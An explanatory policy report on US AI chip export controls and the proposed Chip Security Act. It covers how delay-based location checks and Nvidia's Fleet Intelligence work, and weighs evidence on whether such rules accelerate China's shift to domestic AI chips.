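# Do export controls and mandated chip security features speed the shift to domestic AI hardware?

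## AI chips, export controls and the fear of unmonitored suppliers

AI chips are processors that companies install in data centres to train and run artificial intelligence models. American firms design most of them, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. Congress is now considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to show where they are. Critics say that rules like these push buyers, above all in China, towards domestic chips that outsiders cannot monitor. They argue that governments will therefore lose the ability to verify AI agreements by tracking chips sooner than they otherwise would. This argument combines claims about trade, manufacturing and diplomacy, which are easier to judge separately.

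### What an AI chip is and who makes it

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the whole package that a customer buys. In an AI chip's package, one or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold data and supply it fast enough that the logic dies don't sit idle. Both rest on an interposer, usually a thin slice of silicon with dense copper wiring that connects them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates the price of a B300, one of Nvidia's leading chips, at roughly $40,000. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes tens of thousands of AI chips working together. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent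 of the world's chip output in 2023.

Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Chip design and manufacture are largely separate businesses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Taiwan's TSMC fabricates the logic dies for the big American designers, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging.

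Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at each step of the AI chip supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, and advanced packaging, where TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market, scores 8,100. The extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits all come from one Dutch company, ASML, so that step scores 10,000.

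The main reason is that the work is extremely hard. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Money helps, but slowly. Epoch AI describes customers reportedly offering to finance SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines, yet the shortage should still last through 2027.

### Denying a chip and attaching a condition to it

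An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods to listed countries or users, or allows it only under licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. They also cover foreign-made products that contain more than a minimal amount of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). How BIS reviews applications matters as much as which goods are listed, because an exporter has almost no chance of a licence under a "presumption of denial" but some chance under "case-by-case" review. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best at the time, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

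Besides finished chips, the United States restricts sales of advanced chipmaking machines and, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, bars Chinese firms from using foreign factories such as TSMC's for advanced AI chips. These measures have opposing effects on indigenization, the replacement of foreign chips, and the foreign tools and parts used to make them, with domestic ones. Restricting chip sales raises demand for Chinese chips, but restricting machine sales limits how many China can make. The ban on using foreign factories means Chinese firms must make any advanced AI chips at home, where outsiders can't see production.

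A chip security feature is a function in the chip, or in the software that runs it, that lets someone check or enforce a condition after the sale. Location verification, for instance, gives evidence that a chip is in or near the place its export was approved for. Offline licensing is more drastic because the chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), Nvidia already has software that can indicate the country where some of its newer chips are running, but the company stresses that it cannot use this software to disable them.

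When BIS blocks a chip sale under export controls, the buyer must look elsewhere or go without, whatever it thinks of American technology. A mandated security feature, such as a location check, still allows the sale, so the buyer can weigh the chip's advantages against the check and may well accept it.

Export controls and chip security features overlap in practice. BIS licences for the H200 already bar buyers from reselling the chips freely or letting unauthorised outsiders use them remotely, but Tang and Tran expect American officials to have great difficulty auditing compliance once the chips are in China. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, and for what, but provide no way to do so. Security features are meant to make those checks possible. O'Gara and colleagues argue that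 the features could also spare some buyers from being denied chips, because Washington would have less reason to extend controls to countries used by smugglers if a reliable location check showed where chips had ended up. O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments would need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls.

So a security feature that critics expect to drive customers away might also keep some. Making the feature a condition of sale helps buyers whom BIS would otherwise refuse, but it only burdens those who could already buy freely.

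### The claim in five links

Advocates of verifiable international AI agreements care who supplies the chips because chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Frontier training runs need buildings and power that others can detect, and sellers can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a regime that tracks every new AI chip from the factory, through packaging, to a monitored data centre. They judge it technically feasible today because so few firms make the essential parts; at worst, governments could halt production at a handful of sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment would make verification easier by reducing the number of countries that have to take part. Any such regime would miss chips from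 a second supply chain in a country that admitted no inspectors.

Advocates of verification and critics of the chip rules both broadly want the supply chain to stay concentrated, but they disagree about what keeps it that way. Barnett recommends both export controls on chipmaking equipment and location tracking that owners cannot switch off. Tang and Tran warn that each added layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which American firms have influence over China's AI industry. Ansari reports a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while lax ones let evasion persist. The warning and the model show that controls and monitoring could speed the shift to domestic hardware, but neither measures the size of the effect.

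For the critics' conclusion to follow, five things have to be true.

1. **A US rule makes buyers lose access to American chips, or trust in them.** Denial removes access by definition. A location check can cost only trust, and it does so if buyers or their governments suspect a backdoor (a hidden way for an outsider to read from or control a device) or a kill switch (a way to disable it remotely). Chinese regulators voiced such a suspicion in 2025, when they summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip.

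2. **The buyers have another supplier.** A buyer who distrusts American chips and has no good alternative will complain and keep buying. A buyer who loses access may turn to smugglers, or rent computing time abroad, and in both cases still ends up on American chips.

3. **The extra demand becomes extra domestic capacity.** An order is not yet a chip. If Chinese factories already sell everything they can make, and memory limits how much that is, new orders lengthen the queue. Higher revenue could still pay for new factories, but that takes years.

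4. **That capacity is unmonitored.** "Unmonitored" here means that nobody outside the country can count the chips or check what they do. This is a political fact as much as a technical one, since a government that joined an agreement could open its factories to inspectors.

5. **All this happens sooner than it would have anyway.** China was investing heavily in its own chips before any security mandate came up, and a rule that merely accompanies a shift has not caused it. Tang and Tran observed that even the decision to allow H200 sales did not appear to be altering China's push for self-sufficiency. If easier access does not slow that push, a new condition may not speed it up much. Their memo appeared only weeks after the decision, though, so this is early evidence.

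The claim fails if any of its five links fails, so it can be weak even when each link is plausible. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that those before it hold, all five hold only about a third of the time. The links also have to hold for the same rule. Evidence that export controls sent Chinese firms to Huawei does not show that a location check would do so, because those firms may have already left. The relevant effect of a security mandate is the change it causes beyond that caused by existing export controls.

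### Four measures of indigenization

Arguments about the second and third links usually rely on a figure for how far China has replaced foreign chips. These figures measure at least four different things and can support opposite conclusions.

The most common measure of the shift to domestic hardware is the share of units sold. Chinese makers sold nearly 41 per cent of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, and Nvidia sold 55 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). In August 2026 the market researcher TrendForce (2026) projected that domestic products would take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end market that year. The two figures may differ partly because the first covers all accelerator cards and the second only high-end chips. Measuring the world market instead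 of China's makes an even larger difference. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* puts Chinese vendors' share of the world market at about 13 per cent in 2026.

Chip counts ignore differences in performance. Measuring the share of computing capacity corrects for this, usually by converting each chip into H100-equivalents, which are multiples of one Nvidia H100 based on peak specifications. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In capacity, the estimates are 0.88 million H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The true gap is probably wider, because peak specifications don't account for software, where Huawei is well behind.

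An invented example shows how far apart unit share and capacity share can drift. Suppose a country buys 100,000 AI chips in a year:

| | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Imported | 20,000 | 6 | 120,000 |

Domestic makers have 80 per cent of the units and 25 per cent of the capacity. If imports stopped and domestic factories made as many chips as before, both shares would rise to 100 per cent, but the capacity the country adds each year would fall by three quarters. A rising market share is therefore poor evidence that lost American sales have turned into new Chinese capacity. Testing that requires figures for the absolute amount that Chinese factories produce.

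Chips designed in China can still depend on foreign parts and tools. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 still depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. China is unlikely to have its own versions of the most advanced lithography machines before 2030. Foreign parts matter for verification because someone outside China can count or cut off the supply, at least when the parts move through legal channels.

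The ability to train frontier models comes last. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and in June 2026 Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips ran models successfully but still struggled to train them. This has changed quickly. 정 (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* on the Korean site iNews24, describes a 285-billion-parameter model that China Telecom trained from start to finish on 8,192 Huawei chips, and a Meituan model that used 50,000 domestic accelerators. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model on Huawei chips too, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

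Large-scale training on Chinese chips is thus possible, and the number of chips seems to be the tighter limit. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that when the AI company MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, its founder gave the model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint. For an agreement that limits training, however, the size of the largest unmonitored cluster matters more than China's share of the world's chips. Barnett notes that untracked chips could undermine such an agreement once there were enough of them for a single large training run, even if inspectors could account for most of the world's supply.

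## What US chip security rules would require and how location checks work

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version (H.R. 3447) the same month. Lawmakers have since loosened the bill, so objections to the original text may not apply to later versions.

### The first text

The House bill as introduced, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to impose the main requirement. After that, covered chips could go to a foreign country, or to a new user inside one, only if they had a chip security mechanism that verified their location. The bill defined this mechanism very broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure.

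The bill would cover goods under a few export classification numbers, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. BIS already uses these numbers for its AI chip controls, so the bill would add a new condition to goods on the existing list. But the condition would apply in every foreign country, covering a data centre in Germany as well as one in Malaysia.

Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

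Under the rest of the bill, Commerce would have a year to study what further mechanisms to add, and then up to two years to require any it found appropriate. The study would cover ways to prevent tampering, ways to confirm what kind of computation a chip is doing ("workload verification"), and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. A remote kill switch would fit that last description, so the text gave some basis for the fear that location checks were a first step towards one, even though the bill ordered only a study.

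Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. This record may matter more for compute-based verification than the location check does, because inspectors would need a list of chips to start from. It would be incomplete, though, because it would leave out chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

### A choice of methods

A draft substitute for the House bill, dated 15 July 2025, changed much of this. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), Commerce would have a year to act. As evidence, it could accept a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site, or a periodic certification by a company headquartered in the United States that all its chips are accounted for. It could also accept signals to a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) or any other method that can establish a chip's location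 with significant confidence.

| | House bill, May 2025 | Draft substitute, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the location requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Methods named | None | Audits, certifications, landmark servers, others that Commerce accepts |
| What later mechanisms should prevent | Unauthorised use, access or exploitation | Diversion |
| Disabling functions | On the list for study | No instruction to require them |
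| Foreign competitors | Not mentioned | Yearly assessment and a possible waiver |

Only companies headquartered in the US and their subsidiaries can use the certification route, and only for chips they keep under continuous and secure control. Microsoft or Amazon could presumably certify the chips in their own data centres abroad, but a Malaysian or Emirati cloud company would have to accept auditors, signals or any other method Commerce allowed. The burden would therefore fall more heavily on foreign-owned buyers, who are also the most likely to consider another supplier.

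The change from "use" to "diversion" narrows the bill considerably, because diversion concerns where a chip is and who has it, not what a legitimate owner does with it. The drafters appear to have struck both workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the list for study. This is a setback for advocates of compute-based verification, since verifying an agreement that limits training requires evidence of how chips are used.

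The draft also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a function that stops a chip working outside an approved area). The disclaimer also covers location checks built into the hardware. It does not forbid Commerce to require any of these features, however, and the draft still lets Commerce make enhanced mechanisms compulsory later. The wording probably wouldn't do much to reassure a foreign government that already distrusted Washington.

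The drafters evidently also considered that buyers might switch to foreign chips. Commerce would assess every year how foreign AI chips compare with American ones. If it saw a need, it could issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology or tools. If that failed, and enough foreign chips were available to undermine the act's goals, Commerce could waive the act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. This waiver addresses the case that critics describe, but Commerce could use it only once foreign chips were already plentiful, and many buyers might have switched by then.

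In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version, which sets a one-year deadline and lets Commerce choose among audits, attestations and signal-based checks.

### The defence bill of December 2026

Few bills on technology exports get their own vote. Sponsors usually try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July, the plan was to add three chip measures to the Senate's version, after the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced all three with significant bipartisan support, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Beijing denounced the move within days (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes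 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

The Chip Security Act is one of the three. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese firms' remote use of such chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines from suppliers such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

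Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the package, so it needed only his approval, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The leaders expected to release the combined bill within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the bill still allows a choice of methods.

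None of this is law yet, and such agreements can fall through. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, against a similar measure called the GAIN AI Act, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The administration is also reluctant to block more chip sales. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips for China were needed, as ABC News reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But he was talking about which chips China may buy, not about tracking. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants exported chips tagged so that officials can tell which country each one goes to. If Congress enacts the package in December with the one-year deadline, the location requirement will take effect around the end of 2027.

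If Congress passed all three bills together, their separate effects would be hard to measure. The AI Overwatch Act would deny chips to Chinese buyers, the MATCH Act would make it harder for Chinese factories to replace them, and the Chip Security Act would add a location requirement to the sales that remain. A Chinese company that bought more Huawei chips in 2028 would be responding to all three, and it would be hard to tell how much the location requirement had contributed.

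### How a delay-based location check works

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the sender is nearby. A delay-based check uses this fact in four steps.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before. Because the number is new, nobody can prepare an answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Only that key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
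3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half the time counts:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the signal travels 200 km per millisecond and the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. A more cautious checker could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,500 km.

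Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's approved site is in Malaysia. Hainan, the island at China's southern end, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even on the cautious figure. The chip could still be outside Malaysia, because a circle of 1,000 km around Singapore also includes much of Indonesia. A second server elsewhere would give a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

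The true distance is usually much shorter than the bound because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign its response. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound. If a chip 300 km away answers over 450 km of cable, the round trip takes 4.5 milliseconds. Equipment and signing might add another 1.5 milliseconds, for a total of 6 milliseconds and a bound of 600 km, twice the real distance.

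These errors can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow network can cause a correctly located chip to fail a check but cannot cause a distant one to pass. A failed check can be repeated, and the fastest of many replies gives the tightest bound on the chip's distance. A failure is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, while a pass is fairly strong evidence of location, provided that the reply came from the chip in question.

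Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. By the simple formula, a bound that tight requires a reply within a third of a millisecond, which leaves almost no time for network equipment or signing. Achieving it would require a server very near the data centre, and perhaps a way to correct for known delays. For most purposes the law does not need such precision. Twenty miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it would be less useful at a site in northern Vietnam close to the Chinese border, and it would not reveal that a dealer had passed chips to another company across town.

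### What a check would cost

The messages would use very little bandwidth. If each exchange took 2 kilobytes, and each of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 answered once an hour, the traffic would total about 12 gigabytes an hour. That is roughly what four households use when each streams a film in high definition. Producing an occasional signature wouldn't take up a noticeable share of a chip's time either.

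The money would go on running landmark servers close enough to the data centres to be useful, keeping them secure, maintaining the software, and following up when a chip doesn't respond. Following up may well be the largest task, because chips also stop responding when they break or are in storage. On-site audits need no new technology, but people have to travel to each site and count the chips, so the cost grows with the number of sites.

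Both versions of the bill would have Commerce study the drawbacks of anything more ambitious, including cost, lost performance and new security weaknesses. The study would also have to estimate what an adversary would spend to defeat each method at scale. That estimate is more useful for judging a check, because smugglers care about their cost per chip. Adding $10 to the cost of smuggling a $40,000 chip achieves nothing, but adding $20,000 might end most of the trade, even if the check can be broken.

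### What a check reveals, and how it differs from a kill switch

A successful check shows which chip answered, when, and roughly how far it was from the server. It does not show what the chip is computing or for whom. The checks would not flag a Chinese company that rents computing time in an approved Malaysian data centre, because every chip there is where it should be. The AI Overwatch Act deals with remote access separately for this reason.

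A location check is therefore only a first step in verifying an AI agreement. It could support a claim such as "these 50,000 chips are in this region", which would tell inspectors where to look.

A kill switch lets an outsider disable a chip with a remote command. A location check only times the chip's reply to a message, and the chip keeps working whatever the result. If the chip turns up in the wrong country, the exporter reports it to BIS, which may investigate or refuse the exporter's next licence. Geofencing combines the two functions, so the chip stops working if the location check fails.

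A data centre operator cannot easily confirm that the code answering a landmark server does nothing else, or that the next software update will leave it unchanged. The same is true of most of the firmware in any modern chip, so buyers already had reason to worry about hidden functions. Under a mandate, they would have a specific piece of code to worry about and would know that the US government had taken an interest in it.

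Determined operators may be able to defeat a location check, particularly if they have physical possession of the chips and a government's resources behind them. The check is more likely to work against dealers who resell chips for profit, because they would have to defeat it cheaply and thousands of times. A location check that is good enough for export enforcement may therefore not be good enough for arms control, where the violator could be a state hiding a cluster banned by treaty.

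### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's existing location software, Fleet Intelligence, does a version of this check. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent reports on every enrolled machine in near real time, according to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*.

Most of what Nvidia's service reports is meant to help operators run their data centres and is unrelated to smuggling. Nvidia presented it as a way to track spikes in power use, see how busy chips and memory are, find hotspots before they cause damage, and catch faulty parts or inconsistent software settings. The dashboard also shows where the chips are, according to TechSpot. PC Guide, citing a Reuters report, explains that the service estimates location from the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, and that the result is about as accurate as IP geolocation, which guesses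 a machine's location from its internet address. IP geolocation usually gets the country right but often misses the city.

The service can also check a chip's integrity through attestation, in which the chip supplies cryptographic evidence and Nvidia compares it with reference records. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* reports that the service monitors three generations of Nvidia chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offers attestation only for the newer two. The H200, which BIS may now license for China, is a Hopper chip, so the service can monitor it but cannot use attestation to check its integrity.

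According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is only about 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Coverage should grow, because Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the free tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

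Fleet Intelligence collects far more data than a timed location check, including figures on power and utilisation. These show when a customer's chips are busy and how hard they are working, though not which model the customer is training. A customer who fears spying has better reason to object to this than to a location check alone. The July 2025 draft would require evidence of location but nothing about workload, so a separate tool that answered challenges and collected no other data could satisfy it. Buyers may still judge the mandate by the software Nvidia asks them to install.

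### The dispute over feasibility

Chipmakers and the bill's supporters disagree about whether location checks are ready to become law. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsored the House bill, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Nvidia's public objections that summer were mainly about security. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted the company as writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them and they would lead to other weaknesses.

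That is a good argument against a secret function or one that can disable the chip. It is much weaker against a location check whose design is public and which cannot change what the chip does. Some risk remains, because any program that communicates with an outside server gives attackers another target. But Nvidia now asks customers to run such a program, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable.

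Fleet Intelligence also supports Foster on the narrow point that Nvidia can use software alone to estimate the location of chips it has already sold. It does not prove that such checks are ready for a mandate. The service began as an option for customers who wanted to monitor their own equipment and had every reason to keep it running properly. Their use of it does not show how well it would work on an operator with something to hide. That matters because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing its chips were reaching China illegally, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

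The bill's wording makes this dispute somewhat less important. Both the first text and the July 2025 draft limit Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, so Commerce could not require a mechanism that nobody had built by then. The July draft would also let Commerce fall back on audits. The objection that signal-based checks are unproven is therefore a reason to use a different method, and it does not undermine the rest of the act.

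Audits, however, work only where a government lets the auditors in. Where it does, they could suit a buyer who trusts neither Nvidia's software nor the US government's intentions, because the buyer could keep its chips disconnected from any outside server and let inspectors count them in person.

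## How export controls moved Chinese demand and money to domestic chips

A location requirement would add to four years of chip export controls, which have already changed what Chinese companies buy. Nvidia's share of the chips sold in China has fallen steeply, and Huawei and several smaller firms have taken over much of the business. It is less clear how much of this the controls caused, because the Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and has recently begun to keep them out itself.

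### From a ban to a domestic sale

A chip control first lowers the quality of the chips buyers can get from abroad. When BIS blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, the A800 and H800, and later the H20 when BIS blocked those too. Huawei therefore only had to match the best chip Nvidia could still legally sell in China, rather than Nvidia's best chip overall, to win Chinese customers.

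Software is the next obstacle to switching. Developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. These programs don't run unchanged on CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Engineers have to rewrite the routines that do the heaviest arithmetic, check that a model trained on the new chips behaves like one trained on the old ones, and work out why long runs on thousands of chips crash. A company does much of this work only once, so even a temporary ban can have lasting effects.

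An invented example shows why. Suppose a company can do its computing for $1 billion on Nvidia's best chips. Domestic chips would cost $1.3 billion for the same work, plus $100 million to convert the software, so the company stays with Nvidia. An export control then limits it to a weaker Nvidia chip, which would raise the cost to $1.5 billion, so it switches. Later Washington relaxes the control, and a better Nvidia chip brings the cost down to $1.25 billion. A company that had never switched would buy that chip, but this one has already paid for the conversion. Returning to Nvidia would save it only $50 million, which may not be worth the risk of another ban.

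New orders also bring in money for the next generation of chips. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, took in 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times its revenue a year earlier, and made a profit after years of losses. Investors put another 8 billion yuan into Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors, when it listed in Shanghai that December. Two of the biggest buyers, Alibaba and Baidu, have also become suppliers by designing their own AI chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that chips designed by Chinese internet companies will take 23 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 20 per cent in 2025.

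Governments then add subsidies and purchasing rules. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips, which need more power for the same work. Subsidies also appear to affect research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, a study of publicly listed Chinese manufacturers, found that firms on American export blacklists raised their research intensity by 16.58 per cent the following year. The increase came partly through government subsidies, and also through changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks.

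Chinese factories are short of memory and advanced machines, so more money does not guarantee more chips. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply in June 2026, according to an analyst quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

### Controls and countermeasures since 2022

The October 2022 rules covered both the chips China could buy and the machines it could use to make its own. CEPA's *export controls the keys to forging a transatlantic tech shield* describes them as part of a change in US aims. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies, but Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said it now wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

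Beijing answered each round, though not always with measures that helped its chipmakers:

| Date | US measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS blocks the A100 and H100 and restricts advanced chipmaking machines | In May 2023 the internet regulator tells operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the ban to the A800 and H800 | In May 2024 the state sets up a third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) |
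| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese | The next day Beijing bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, and Washington agrees in July to grant licences | Regulators discourage purchases of the H20, and by November they tell state-funded data centres not to use foreign AI chips |
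| January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200 | Chinese companies need approval at home to import Nvidia chips that US rules allow |

The ban on gallium exports hurt American manufacturers but did not increase demand for Huawei chips. The chip fund helps suppliers but leaves buyers free to choose. The guidance of November 2025 removed that choice for some buyers. According to Reuters, which first reported the guidance, regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Because most Chinese data centres have received some public money, the guidance could affect much of the market. Beijing has not published it, so it is hard to know how strictly officials apply it.

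By early 2026, Washington and Beijing were both restricting chip sales to China, Washington through export licences and Beijing through import approvals. According to ABC News, Beijing had already turned to promoting domestic chips when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200. American controls had stalled H200 sales at first, but the main obstacle then shifted increasingly to the Chinese side.

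### How much of the market Nvidia has left

By IDC's count, Nvidia supplied 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. That was 34 per cent of all shipments. Huawei supplied 572,000, or 28 per cent, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows shipped more than a year earlier.

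Jensen Huang gives much more dramatic figures. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and in October 2025 he told investors that its share had fallen to zero. Huang has campaigned against the controls and has an interest in making the loss sound large, but other estimates also differ widely from IDC's:

| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
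|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nvidia's share of units shipped | 55% | 34% (first half) |
| Bernstein, a brokerage | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market | About 40% | About 8% (forecast) |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | All foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market | 34% | 21% (forecast) |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | All foreign suppliers' share of high-end chips | Not given | Just over 10% (projection) |

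Some of the gap probably comes from counting units rather than money. If Nvidia's 678,000 chips sold for an average of $8,000 and Huawei's 572,000 for $20,000 (both prices are invented), Nvidia would have sold more chips but earned $5.4 billion to Huawei's $11.4 billion. IDC's count also covers all accelerator cards, not only high-end ones.

IDC also did not say which Nvidia chips it had counted in the 34 per cent, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia is not allowed to sell either chip to China, so any in the count would have arrived by other routes. Huang's "zero" presumably refers to the advanced chips that Nvidia itself sells to Chinese data centres, because it cannot be true of all the Nvidia chips that reach them.

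IDC's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that domestic chips replaced most of the lost imports. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent to 678,000, which implies a loss of roughly 530,000 from about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Huawei gained at most about 270,000, or half of that, and other Chinese firms made up much of the rest. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives IDC's total for the half-year as 2.008 million chips. Of these, 1.016 million were more specialised designs, such as Huawei's, rather than graphics processors (GPUs), the type that Nvidia makes. Shipments of the specialised chips had risen by about 80 per cent in a year, or some 450,000 chips.

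In units, domestic suppliers came close to filling the gap. The half-year total was about half of the roughly 4 million chips IDC counted for all of 2025. The effect on computing capacity is harder to judge. The H20, which Nvidia was selling in early 2025, is much slower at arithmetic than Huawei's 910C, so a Huawei chip that replaced an H20 may have added capacity. If the buyer would otherwise have bought an H200, the Huawei chip almost certainly added none.

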